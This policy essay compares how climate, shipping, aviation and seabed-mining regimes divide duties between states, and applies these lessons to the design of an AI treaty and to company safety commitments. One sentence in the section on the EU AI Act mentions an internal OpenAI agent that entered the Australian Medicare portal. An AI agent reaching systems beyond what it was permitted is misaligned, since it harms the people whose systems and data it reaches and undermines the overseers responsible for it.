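According to Rajamani, the Obama administration planned to join by executive agreement, without a Senate vote, because the Senate had resisted climate treaties for years. It could probably do so only if existing American law was enough to carry out the agreement, and no American law set a national emission target. The United States therefore wanted the "shall" changed, but if the French reopened a finished text, other governments could also ask for changes, and several developing countries threatened to. After hurried talks in the hall and between senior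 officials, the convention's secretariat declared the "shall" a typographical error and replaced it with "should".

This let the United States join, but it also made leaving easier, because a later president could undo a commitment an earlier one had made without the Senate. An American president would face the same choice over AI. A treaty with a binding duty to test frontier models would need either a federal testing law or the votes of 67 senators. The president would need neither for a treaty in which states "should" test, but the next administration could drop it.

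### Does a self-chosen duty have any limits?

Rajamani describes self-differentiation under the Paris Agreement as "bounded". States choose their targets, but the expectations in Article 4, the reports and the stocktake limit that choice. She considers this a practical solution to the most disputed subject and thinks it brought in more countries. She also sees a loss, because a state that chooses its own target will consider its circumstances and capabilities, but little room remains for adjusting its duty to the harm it has caused. In the rules on emission cuts, capacity therefore survived as a ground for differentiating duties much better than contribution to the harm did.

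Voigt and Ferreira find more legal force in the Paris Agreement, arguing that its phrase "highest possible ambition" implies a standard of due diligence. They call the system dynamic because the standard applies again to each new contribution, so a country's duty grows with its means. In 2025, the International Court of Justice similarly found that states have limited discretion over their contributions.

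If a rich country submits a weak target, other governments can, on Rajamani's reading, criticise it for disappointing an expectation, while on Voigt and Ferreira's reading a court could find that it had been careless. The court would need a way to tell the highest possible ambition from a lower one. Voigt, Sauter and Guerreiro Teixeira (2025) work on legal and scientific indicators for this purpose in *The Legal Power of Highest Possible Ambition*. Until governments or courts accept such indicators, each country mostly judges its own ambition.

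Critics think the principle has lost its content. *A Different Differentiation*, an article in ECO, the newsletter that climate campaigners publish during the talks, warned before the Paris Agreement that "self-differentiation is not good enough" and that dividing duties by negotiating power was no better. The campaigners wanted each country's duties to change with its development and capability. Legal critics have since argued that self-chosen targets leave the principle dependent on political peer pressure, with little legal accountability.

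The criticism is fair for emission cuts. If a government may choose any target and call it fair, critics cannot use the principle to show that the target is too low. The criticism is less convincing for finance, where developed countries still have a separate legal duty. Governments also could not simply have kept the Kyoto version, which by 2015 bound countries with a small and falling share of emissions and had lost the support of Japan, Russia and Canada.

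### What the pledges add up to

In October 2026, the UN Environment Programme published its annual comparison of countries' pledges with the temperature goal, which is to keep warming well below 2°C and to try for 1.5°C. Mail & Guardian's *UN warns world will exceed 1.5°C global warming target* (2026) reports the main results:

| If governments | Warming by 2100 |
|---|---|
| Continue their current policies | 2.8°C |
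| Fully carry out their pledges and make similar efforts afterwards | 2.6°C |
| Also meet their net-zero targets | 2.1°C |

Emissions would have to fall by 45 per cent between 2025 and 2035 to stay on the path with the least overshoot. Governments' pledges would cut them by 11 to 15 per cent, about a quarter to a third of the required reduction.

The outlook has also worsened. Down To Earth's *New climate pledges fail to 'move the needle' on warming* (2025) reports that a year earlier the same programme had projected 2.3 to 2.5°C if pledges were fully met. NDTV's *World On Track For 2.6 Degrees Celsius Warming This Century* (2026) cites one of the report's authors, who attributed the change to the American withdrawal and to upward revisions of past emissions. Projections were higher still, at 3°C or more, when governments met in Paris. Cheap solar panels and electric cars explain much of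 the improvement since then, and it is hard to say how much faster or slower they would have spread under another treaty like Kyoto.

Many countries have also neglected the part of the agreement that binds them. Every state was supposed to submit a new contribution for 2035 during 2025. By the end of September, only 60 parties had submitted or announced one. They accounted for 63 per cent of world emissions, so larger emitters had been more punctual.

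The United States left the agreement in 2020, rejoined in 2021 and left again in January 2026. It had pledged to cut emissions to at least 61 per cent below their 2005 level by 2035. Emissions had fallen by 17 per cent when the government abandoned the target, according to Nation Thailand's *UN warns world failing to curb global warming* (2025). The UN then removed the American pledge from its calculations, which made the gap between the world's pledges and its policies look smaller even though no government had increased its efforts. In 2025 American emissions rose by 133 million tonnes, far more than any other country's.

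The United States has left the Paris Agreement twice, even though the agreement gave China a target and let the United States set its own at any level. This weakens the usual explanation that the United States rejected Kyoto because China had no target, as senators objected in 1997. Removing the fixed list made it possible for an American president to join, but since then changes of government in Washington have affected American participation more than the way the treaty divides duties.

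The division between developed and developing countries survives in the rules on finance, where the dispute continues. In Baku in 2024, governments set a new goal of at least $300 billion a year by 2035, with developed countries taking the lead. They also called on "all actors" to work towards $1.3 trillion, the amount many developing countries had asked for. No particular country or group is responsible for the larger sum. Developed countries are responsible for the $300 billion as a group, but the goal doesn't set each country's share, so no other developed country has to replace what the United States stops paying.

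The latest conference, in Antalya in November 2026, changed little on either subject. Developing countries had wanted a two-year programme focused on developed countries' duty to pay. Governments instead agreed on a programme for 2027 and 2028 on Article 9 as a whole, and the Delhi-based Centre for Science and Environment considered the outcome mostly procedural, according to Down To Earth's *Fractured outcome at COP31 as rich nations block progress on key issues* (2026). Donors pledged about $50 million to the Adaptation Fund, whose target for 2026 to 2029 is at least $1.2 billion.

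Governments also failed to agree on guidance about what a national contribution should contain, according to Chatterjee and Kung's *'Antalya pact' at COP 31 collapses as EU brinkmanship derails decision* (2026). A common format would make it easier to compare pledges and to embarrass a government whose pledge was weak. The conference's general declaration collapsed too. Carbon Brief's *COP31* (2026) reports that the EU, Britain and several vulnerable countries rejected a text without clear references to curbing fossil fuels. Chatterjee and Kung, who write for Third World Network, blame the EU for insisting on a plan that more than 100 developing countries did not support. Whichever account is fairer, governments in Antalya could not agree on what to press one another to do, and the system relies on that pressure.

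### What AI companies have promised

The AI commitments that most resemble the Paris Agreement's method come from companies. In Seoul in May 2024, sixteen developers, including OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, the Emirati company G42 and the Chinese company Zhipu (now Z.ai), promised to publish safety frameworks for their most capable models. Each would set its own thresholds for intolerable risk and would not develop or deploy a model if it could not keep the risks below them. The frameworks were due before the next AI summit, in Paris in February 2025, but several companies missed the deadline.

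This is self-differentiation among companies. OpenAI and Z.ai made the same promise, but each could set its own threshold and choose its own tests. A cautious company could stop at a level of risk that a rival considered acceptable, and both would be keeping the promise.

Anthropic showed in February 2026 how easily a company can change such a promise. Its safety policy had included a pledge to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026), the company dropped this pledge when it rewrote the policy, and said it would not pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. The US Senate reasoned similarly in 1997, when it refused to accept a burden that China did not share. A company may be right that stopping alone would only let a less careful rival take the lead. But if every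 company reasons this way, none will stop, even if each would have stopped had the others done so.

On 29 September 2026, six American companies signed a White House accord with President Trump: Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. They promised internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, according to the Associated Press's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026). The accord is voluntary, and nobody can enforce it in court. No Chinese company signed it, so a signatory that falls behind DeepSeek could use Anthropic's argument again.

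| | Paris Agreement | Company commitments on AI |
|---|---|---|
| Who made them | Nearly every state | Sixteen companies at first in Seoul, six in Washington |
| Common measure of success | The temperature goal | None in Seoul, where each company sets its own thresholds |
| Renewal | Every five years, with an expectation that each pledge will be stronger | No common schedule; a company may weaken its policy |
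| Outside checks | Reports in a common framework and expert review | Whatever the company publishes; an external auditor under the accord |
| Leaving | One year's notice | At any time |

Most importantly, the companies lack a common goal against which anyone could measure their combined promises. The UN can calculate that national pledges lead to 2.6°C of warming, but no one can calculate how much danger would remain if sixteen companies each kept to a different threshold. Governments could at least agree on shared tests and thresholds, so that outsiders could see which company's policy was the weakest.

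A rule against backsliding would also help. The United States abandoned its target despite Article 4(3) of the Paris Agreement, but it had to leave the agreement openly and wait a year for the withdrawal to take effect. Anthropic, by contrast, could change its policy by publishing a new version. If a company had to notify governments before weakening a safety policy, governments would have time to object or pass a law. The notice period would have to be shorter than a year, because a developer may release several generations of models in that time, and a five-year renewal cycle would be far too slow.

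The accord's auditor could tell an individual signatory that its safeguards are inadequate, which the Paris reviewers are not allowed to do. How useful this is will depend on who chooses the auditor and whether the findings become public.

Even with these additions, self-chosen duties would suit only part of an AI treaty. States could reasonably choose how to license their companies or how much to give to a common fund, but the treaty would need to set minimum security standards for dangerous models, because strict security in one country cannot make up for badly guarded model weights in another.

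## What happened when equal rules for ships and airlines met differentiated duties

Duties are harder to divide between states when the companies that must carry them out can move. Unlike the owner of a cement works, a shipowner can respond to stricter rules by registering the same ship in another country and still sail the same route. Governments have argued since 1997 over whether duties in shipping and aviation can differ by state. In both industries, they have mostly kept the rules for companies equal and looked for other ways to treat states differently.

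### Why the principles clashed

Article 2(2) of the Kyoto Protocol required listed developed countries to limit emissions from international ships and flights by working through two UN agencies, the International Maritime Organization (IMO) and the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO). Many developing countries took this to mean that only developed countries had to limit these emissions. But neither agency distinguishes between companies by the wealth of their home country.

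At the IMO, the obstacle was the rule of no more favourable treatment. Under Article 5(4) of MARPOL, the main convention on pollution from ships, parties must apply the convention's requirements to non-parties' ships as far as necessary to ensure that those ships get no better treatment. An inspector in Rotterdam therefore holds a ship from a country outside the convention to the same standard as a Dutch one, and the owner gains nothing from that country's refusal to join. The rule formally covers only non-parties' ships. Parties' own ships are treated equally because MARPOL sets common standards and the IMO's founding treaty aims to remove discrimination in shipping, but governments usually cite "no more favourable treatment" for both groups.

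Similarly, Article 11 of the 1944 Chicago Convention requires each member state to apply its rules on the entry, departure and operation of aircraft to all members' aircraft "without distinction as to nationality".

Equal treatment also has a practical justification. A ship has the nationality of the country that registers it, called the flag state, which is the first to enforce the rules. Many owners choose a flag of convenience, a register in a country with low taxes and light supervision to which the ship has little other connection. *Reconceptualizing Fairness in International Shipping Decarbonisation* (Yang, 2026) traces the practice to Panama's open register in the 1920s and Liberia's in the 1940s. Panama, Liberia and the Marshall Islands now register more than 40 per cent of the world's fleet by carrying capacity, and developing countries as a whole register about three quarters. If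 the IMO had exempted ships with developing countries' flags, most of the fleet would have been exempt immediately, and the other owners would have had a reason to switch flags.

Assigning each ship to its owner's country would be fairer but barely workable. A Greek family might own a ship through a Liberian company set up for that ship alone, hire a manager in Singapore and lease the ship to a Danish carrier. Yang expects owners would respond to such a rule by adding more companies in more countries. Assigning ships by flag would be simple, but it would make the Marshall Islands, which rising seas threaten, responsible for emissions from ships whose profits go mostly to owners elsewhere.

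### Efficiency rules with help instead of exemptions

In July 2011 the IMO's environment committee adopted its first binding rules on ships' carbon emissions. New ships of 400 gross tonnage or more (a measure of internal volume) had to meet a minimum energy efficiency for their type and size, and the minimum would rise in stages. Existing ships of that size had to carry an energy-saving plan. The committee usually decides by consensus, but this time it voted. Forty-nine states voted in favour, and five, including China, Brazil and Saudi Arabia, voted against.

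The majority made two concessions. Governments promised to promote technical help and technology transfer, especially for developing countries, without fixing an amount. A flag state could also waive the efficiency standard for ships ordered in the first four years, but this option was open to developed countries such as Norway as well as developing ones such as Liberia. In Rajamani's terms, the rules differentiated only through assistance.

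### A fee that would treat states differently when it was spent

In April 2025 the committee approved a far more ambitious plan, the Net-Zero Framework. It would cover ships over 5,000 gross tonnage, which emit 85 per cent of international shipping's carbon dioxide, according to the IMO (2025). Each ship would have to reduce its greenhouse gas emissions per unit of energy, including emissions from producing its fuel.

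Smith, Frosch and colleagues (2025), in *An overview of the discussions from IMO's 83rd Marine Environment Protection Committee*, explain how the fee would work. Each year has a weaker and a stricter target. A ship that beats the stricter target earns credits it can sell. A ship that misses it pays $100 for each tonne of emissions between the two targets. For each tonne above the weaker target, it pays $380 or uses credits that it or another ship has earned.

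The 2030 targets would be 8 and 21 per cent below the 2008 average of 93.3 grams per megajoule. Suppose a ship still emits the 2008 average and uses 400 million megajoules a year, or roughly 10,000 tonnes of fuel oil.

| Part of the ship's emissions | Amount | Fee |
|---|---|---|
| Between the targets | (85.84 − 73.71) g × 400 million = about 4,850 tonnes | $0.49 million at $100 a tonne |
| Above the weaker target | (93.3 − 85.84) g × 400 million = about 2,985 tonnes | $1.13 million at $380 a tonne |

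The owner would owe about $1.6 million whether the ship flew the flag of Norway, Panama or Bangladesh.

States would receive different treatment only when the money was spent. The fees would go into a Net-Zero Fund, which Smith and colleagues expected to collect $11 billion to $12 billion a year in its first three years. The fund would reward ships that used very clean fuels, pay for training and technology in developing countries, and help states that the measures harmed, such as those whose food imports became more expensive. Seas At Risk (2025), an ocean campaign group, notes that under the draft the fund "shall disburse" its revenue, so spending it would be an obligation.

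The draft did not say how much each purpose or country would receive. Smith and colleagues warned that the revenue was too small to both make clean fuels competitive and meet developing countries' needs. Vietnam told the committee that large shipping groups could afford to convert their fleets while smaller firms might fail, and it asked for priority access to the fund. Argentina and Chile complained that the fee would punish developing countries far from their markets. Longer voyages burn more fuel, so treating ships equally can burden countries very unequally.

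Yang argues that vague wording does more harm at the IMO than it did in the Paris Agreement, where each government chose its own target. A two-thirds vote there can create binding fees, so a government wants to know beforehand what its companies will pay and what the country will get back.

### The vote that did not happen

The April 2025 vote approved the framework by 63 to 16, but it only sent the text to governments for a final decision due in October. Instead, Saudi Arabia proposed adjourning for a year, and the motion passed by 57 votes to 49 with 21 abstentions, according to Argus Media's *IMO meeting fails to adopt GHG pricing* (2025). Lloyd's List reported that Russia and China supported the delay and EU countries opposed it, although Greece and Cyprus, which have large shipping industries, abstained. President Trump had threatened sanctions against countries that voted for the framework,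 according to The Straits Times' *Moment of truth for maritime industry at London meet*.

Even if supporters had won the vote, states with more than half of the world's registered tonnage could have overturned the decision by objecting in writing, according to The Maritime Executive's *IMO Fails to Adopt and Adjourns for One Year the Net-Zero Framework*. Panama, Liberia and the Marshall Islands would need only a little support to reach that share. These three small countries have unusual power over the rules that shipowners must follow because so many owners choose to register their ships there.

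By spring 2026 governments were almost evenly split. Schandert counted 55 states that spoke for the framework and 51 that wanted to reopen or weaken it in *IMO Net Zero Framework survives assault but adoption remains uncertain* (2026). The IMO's *Marine Environment Protection Committee "back on track" towards consensus* (2026) reported that the committee then allowed new amendments. A working group in late November ended without an agreed text, and when the committee met on 30 November it cancelled the day reserved for adopting the framework, according to Ship & Bunker's *No Net-Zero Framework Vote This Week as IMO Extends MEPC 85* (2026).

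*IMO Net-Zero Framework Faces Major Overhaul as Climate Talks Stall Again* (Schuler, 2026) reported on 3 December that talks were likely to continue in 2027 on a revised proposal, with the rules taking effect in 2029 instead of 2027. The committee still had to approve its report the next day. The IMO's secretary-general said that any substantive change must also circulate for six months before adoption (*IMO chief warns of another six-month delay*, Cyprus Mail, 2026).

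The delay is only weak evidence against using revenue to help poorer states. The United States opposes any mandatory fee, and a better formula for sharing the revenue would not have changed that. A clearer division of the money might have won over some developing countries, but nobody can tell whether enough of them would have resisted American pressure.

The fund is now in doubt. Japan and several Middle Eastern countries have suggested letting shipowners meet some of their obligations by financing clean shipping projects directly, according to Cyprus Mail's *IMO emissions deal slips towards 2027 as Cyprus shipowners are left waiting* (2026). Ship & Bunker's *IMO Working Group Ends With No Agreed Text* (2026) reports that support for direct payments had grown by late November. Owners would probably choose projects in the busy ports their own ships use. A small island state could then lose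 most of the promised help, even though every ship still faced the same standard.

### Europe's attempt to charge foreign airlines

The European Union tried to act alone on aviation. From January 2012 it required airlines of every nationality to hold emission allowances for all flights that took off or landed at an EU airport. An airline flying from San Francisco to Frankfurt needed allowances for the whole journey, including the part over the United States. The law exempted commercial airlines that made few such flights or emitted less than 10,000 tonnes of carbon dioxide a year on them. The exemption spared many small carriers from poor countries without mentioning nationality.

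American airlines and their trade association challenged the law in a London court, which referred the case to the EU's Court of Justice. They argued that the EU was regulating flights outside its territory and that the Kyoto Protocol had left aviation emissions to ICAO. The Court ruled against them in December 2011. It held that the law applied to aircraft only because they used EU airports, and that the EU may set conditions for using those airports even if aircraft emit part of the pollution elsewhere. It also held that the airlines could not rely on Article 2(2) of the Protocol, which was too imprecise, and that the Chicago Convention did not bind the EU, which is not a party to it.

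The EU won the case but soon gave way. China forbade its airlines to take part without government permission, India refused to cooperate, and the US Congress prepared a law that would let the government stop American airlines from complying. In November 2012, the EU suspended the scheme for flights to other continents, before airlines had to hand over any allowances for them, and it later extended the suspension several times.

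### How CORSIA exempts routes

In 2016, ICAO's members agreed on their own scheme, the Carbon Offsetting and Reduction Scheme for International Aviation (CORSIA). Airlines must offset the industry's emissions above a baseline, currently 85 per cent of the 2019 level, by buying credits from projects that reduce emissions elsewhere. The resolution that created the scheme acknowledges both non-discrimination and common but differentiated responsibilities.

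Governments reconciled equal rules for airlines with differentiated duties for states by exempting some routes. An airline needs credits only for flights between two participating states. Participation is voluntary until the end of 2026. The scheme is meant to include every state with a substantial share of air traffic from 2027, while the least developed countries, small island states and landlocked developing countries stay exempt unless they volunteer.

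In 2026 Britain, the United States and Thailand participate, but India does not. Suppose every airline must offset the same 15 per cent of its emissions on covered routes that year.

| Route | Airline | Emissions on the route | Credits owed |
|---|---|---|---|
| London–New York | British Airways | 100,000 tonnes | 15,000 tonnes |
| London–New York | An Indian airline, if one flew there | 100,000 tonnes | 15,000 tonnes |
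| London–Delhi | British Airways | 100,000 tonnes | None |
| London–Delhi | Air India | 100,000 tonnes | None |

British Airways could not reduce its bill by moving its headquarters to Delhi, because an airline's nationality makes no difference. But passengers can still choose a cheaper route from London to Bangkok by changing planes in Delhi, since both of those flights are exempt and the non-stop flight is covered. This gives an Indian airline a small advantage over a Thai one on a journey between two participating countries. India is due to join in 2027, which should remove the advantage.

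### Sponsors of convenience on the seabed

Deep-sea mining has produced the clearest legal answer to companies that seek out a lenient state. Under the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea, a private company may explore the international seabed only if a state sponsors and supervises it. Nauru, a Pacific island state with little more than 10,000 people, wanted to sponsor a company but feared the cost of liability for an accident. At Nauru's suggestion, the International Seabed Authority asked a chamber of the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea what obligations sponsoring states have.

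In February 2011 the chamber advised that developing and developed sponsoring states generally have the same duties. It reasoned that companies from rich countries would otherwise set up subsidiaries in poor ones, hoping for lighter regulation. It warned that the spread of sponsoring states "of convenience" would endanger the uniform application of the highest environmental standards.

The chamber allowed some variation. Negotiators can write special treatment for developing countries into a particular rule, and how much precaution a state must take may depend on its scientific and technical capability. The chamber also said that developing states should receive help, including training. A sponsor is liable only for damage that results from its own failure to supervise properly.

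The International Court of Justice gave capability a larger role in its 2025 climate opinion. The difference from mining makes sense because a country's greenhouse gases come mostly from people and factories that would be there under any rule, whereas a mining company can choose which state sponsors it. A lighter duty for poor states therefore attracts the mining that the duty is meant to control.

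Equal duties did not stop companies from seeking small states to sponsor them, and they bind only the parties to the convention. In April 2025 The Metals Company, a Canadian firm that owns the company Nauru sponsors, applied for a mining permit from the United States, which never joined the convention. The seabed regime has no equivalent of the port controls on ships that would let other states stop a company from avoiding the convention this way.

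### Could AI developers choose a convenient state?

AI developers are more mobile than cement works but less mobile than ships. A company can change its legal home fairly easily. Manus, an AI agent company founded by Chinese entrepreneurs, moved its headquarters from China to Singapore in 2025. A large data centre stays where it is, but a developer can rent another one abroad and copy a model's weights to it over the internet. The supply of electricity, advanced chips and skilled staff limits the choice of sites. Customers are the hardest to relocate, because they stay in their own countries when a developer moves.

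Suppose a treaty required strict testing but exempted developing countries. An AI developer's options for avoiding the tests would depend on what connects it to a state.

| Duties follow | How a developer could avoid them | What the rule would still miss |
|---|---|---|
| The company's home | Set up a subsidiary in an exempt country and let it own the model | Foreign companies that train models on the state's territory |
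| The place of training | Rent a data centre in an exempt country | Dangerous changes to the model after it leaves the site |
| The place of use | Stop selling in countries with strict rules | Models kept for internal use, stolen weights and attacks from abroad |

The EU's AI Act is mainly a rule of the third kind. It applies to any company that offers a general-purpose model in the EU, wherever the company is based, and to some foreign AI systems whose output people use there. The Act presumes that models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations pose a "systemic risk". Their developers must test them, reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and protect the models against theft. An American developer that trained such a model in the Emirates would have these duties as soon as it sold access in Germany. A developer that breaches them can be fined up to 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover.

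The drafters of the EU AI Act shared the worry behind MARPOL. They explain in the preamble that the Act's copyright duties apply wherever training took place, because no developer should gain an advantage in the EU by following lower standards.

However, a developer that expects little revenue in Europe can avoid the Act by staying out of that market, and people elsewhere can still use its model to attack a European hospital. The Act also largely leaves out models that a company uses only internally. The OpenAI agent that entered the Australian Medicare portal was an internal version, so a similar law in Australia might not have applied to it. Place of use is therefore a good basis for rules about products, but it cannot replace licensing and inspection where developers train their models.

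An AI treaty would be safest if it attached duties to all three places and kept them equal at each, because a developer would then have to find a lenient state for every stage of its work. The weakest-link argument also supports this design. The treaty could also borrow the rule of no more favourable treatment. Members would bar the sale of a frontier model from a non-member unless the model had passed the treaty's tests, so its developer would gain no advantage in their markets from being outside the treaty.

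That rule would be harder to enforce than shipping rules, because a port inspector can board and detain a ship, but a German regulator cannot examine weights on a server in another country. The regulator would have to rely on a certificate from an inspector at the training site, and might have no legal way to stop Germans from downloading an open model.

Political pressure may be a greater danger. The EU was legally in the right in the airline dispute, but it still retreated when China, India and the United States resisted together. If the United States threatened tariffs over a fine on OpenAI, a favourable court judgment would be of little help to the EU. It would be harder to punish many large markets for applying the same rule at once, although American pressure may also have helped to defeat a majority at the IMO.

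### Where differentiation could still sit

States cannot move, so a treaty can treat them differently in their dealings with one another without giving companies a reason to relocate. If developers everywhere paid the same fee on compute, for example, poorer states could receive more of the revenue. Drafters should write the shares into the treaty before asking governments to vote, because too many governments did not know how the Net-Zero Fund would divide its money. A poor state could also let a regional agency inspect its data centres, paid for by the treaty's fund, while the developer met the same standard as in California.

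Thresholds could exempt small companies. The shipping framework leaves out vessels of 5,000 gross tonnage or less, and the EU exempted airlines with low emissions on European routes. A compute threshold would likewise exempt most companies in Malawi without letting OpenAI avoid the rules by moving there. Regulators would have to add together the training runs of related companies, or a large developer could stay under the threshold by dividing its work among subsidiaries.

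A treaty could also follow CORSIA by waiving the fee on AI services sold to users in the poorest countries, whichever company sold them. A hospital in Malawi would then pay less for an American, Chinese or local model. Resellers might route sales to richer countries through Malawi, as a traveller can avoid a covered route by changing planes in Delhi. The fund would lose some income, which it could recover later. The treaty should not waive safety tests in the same way.
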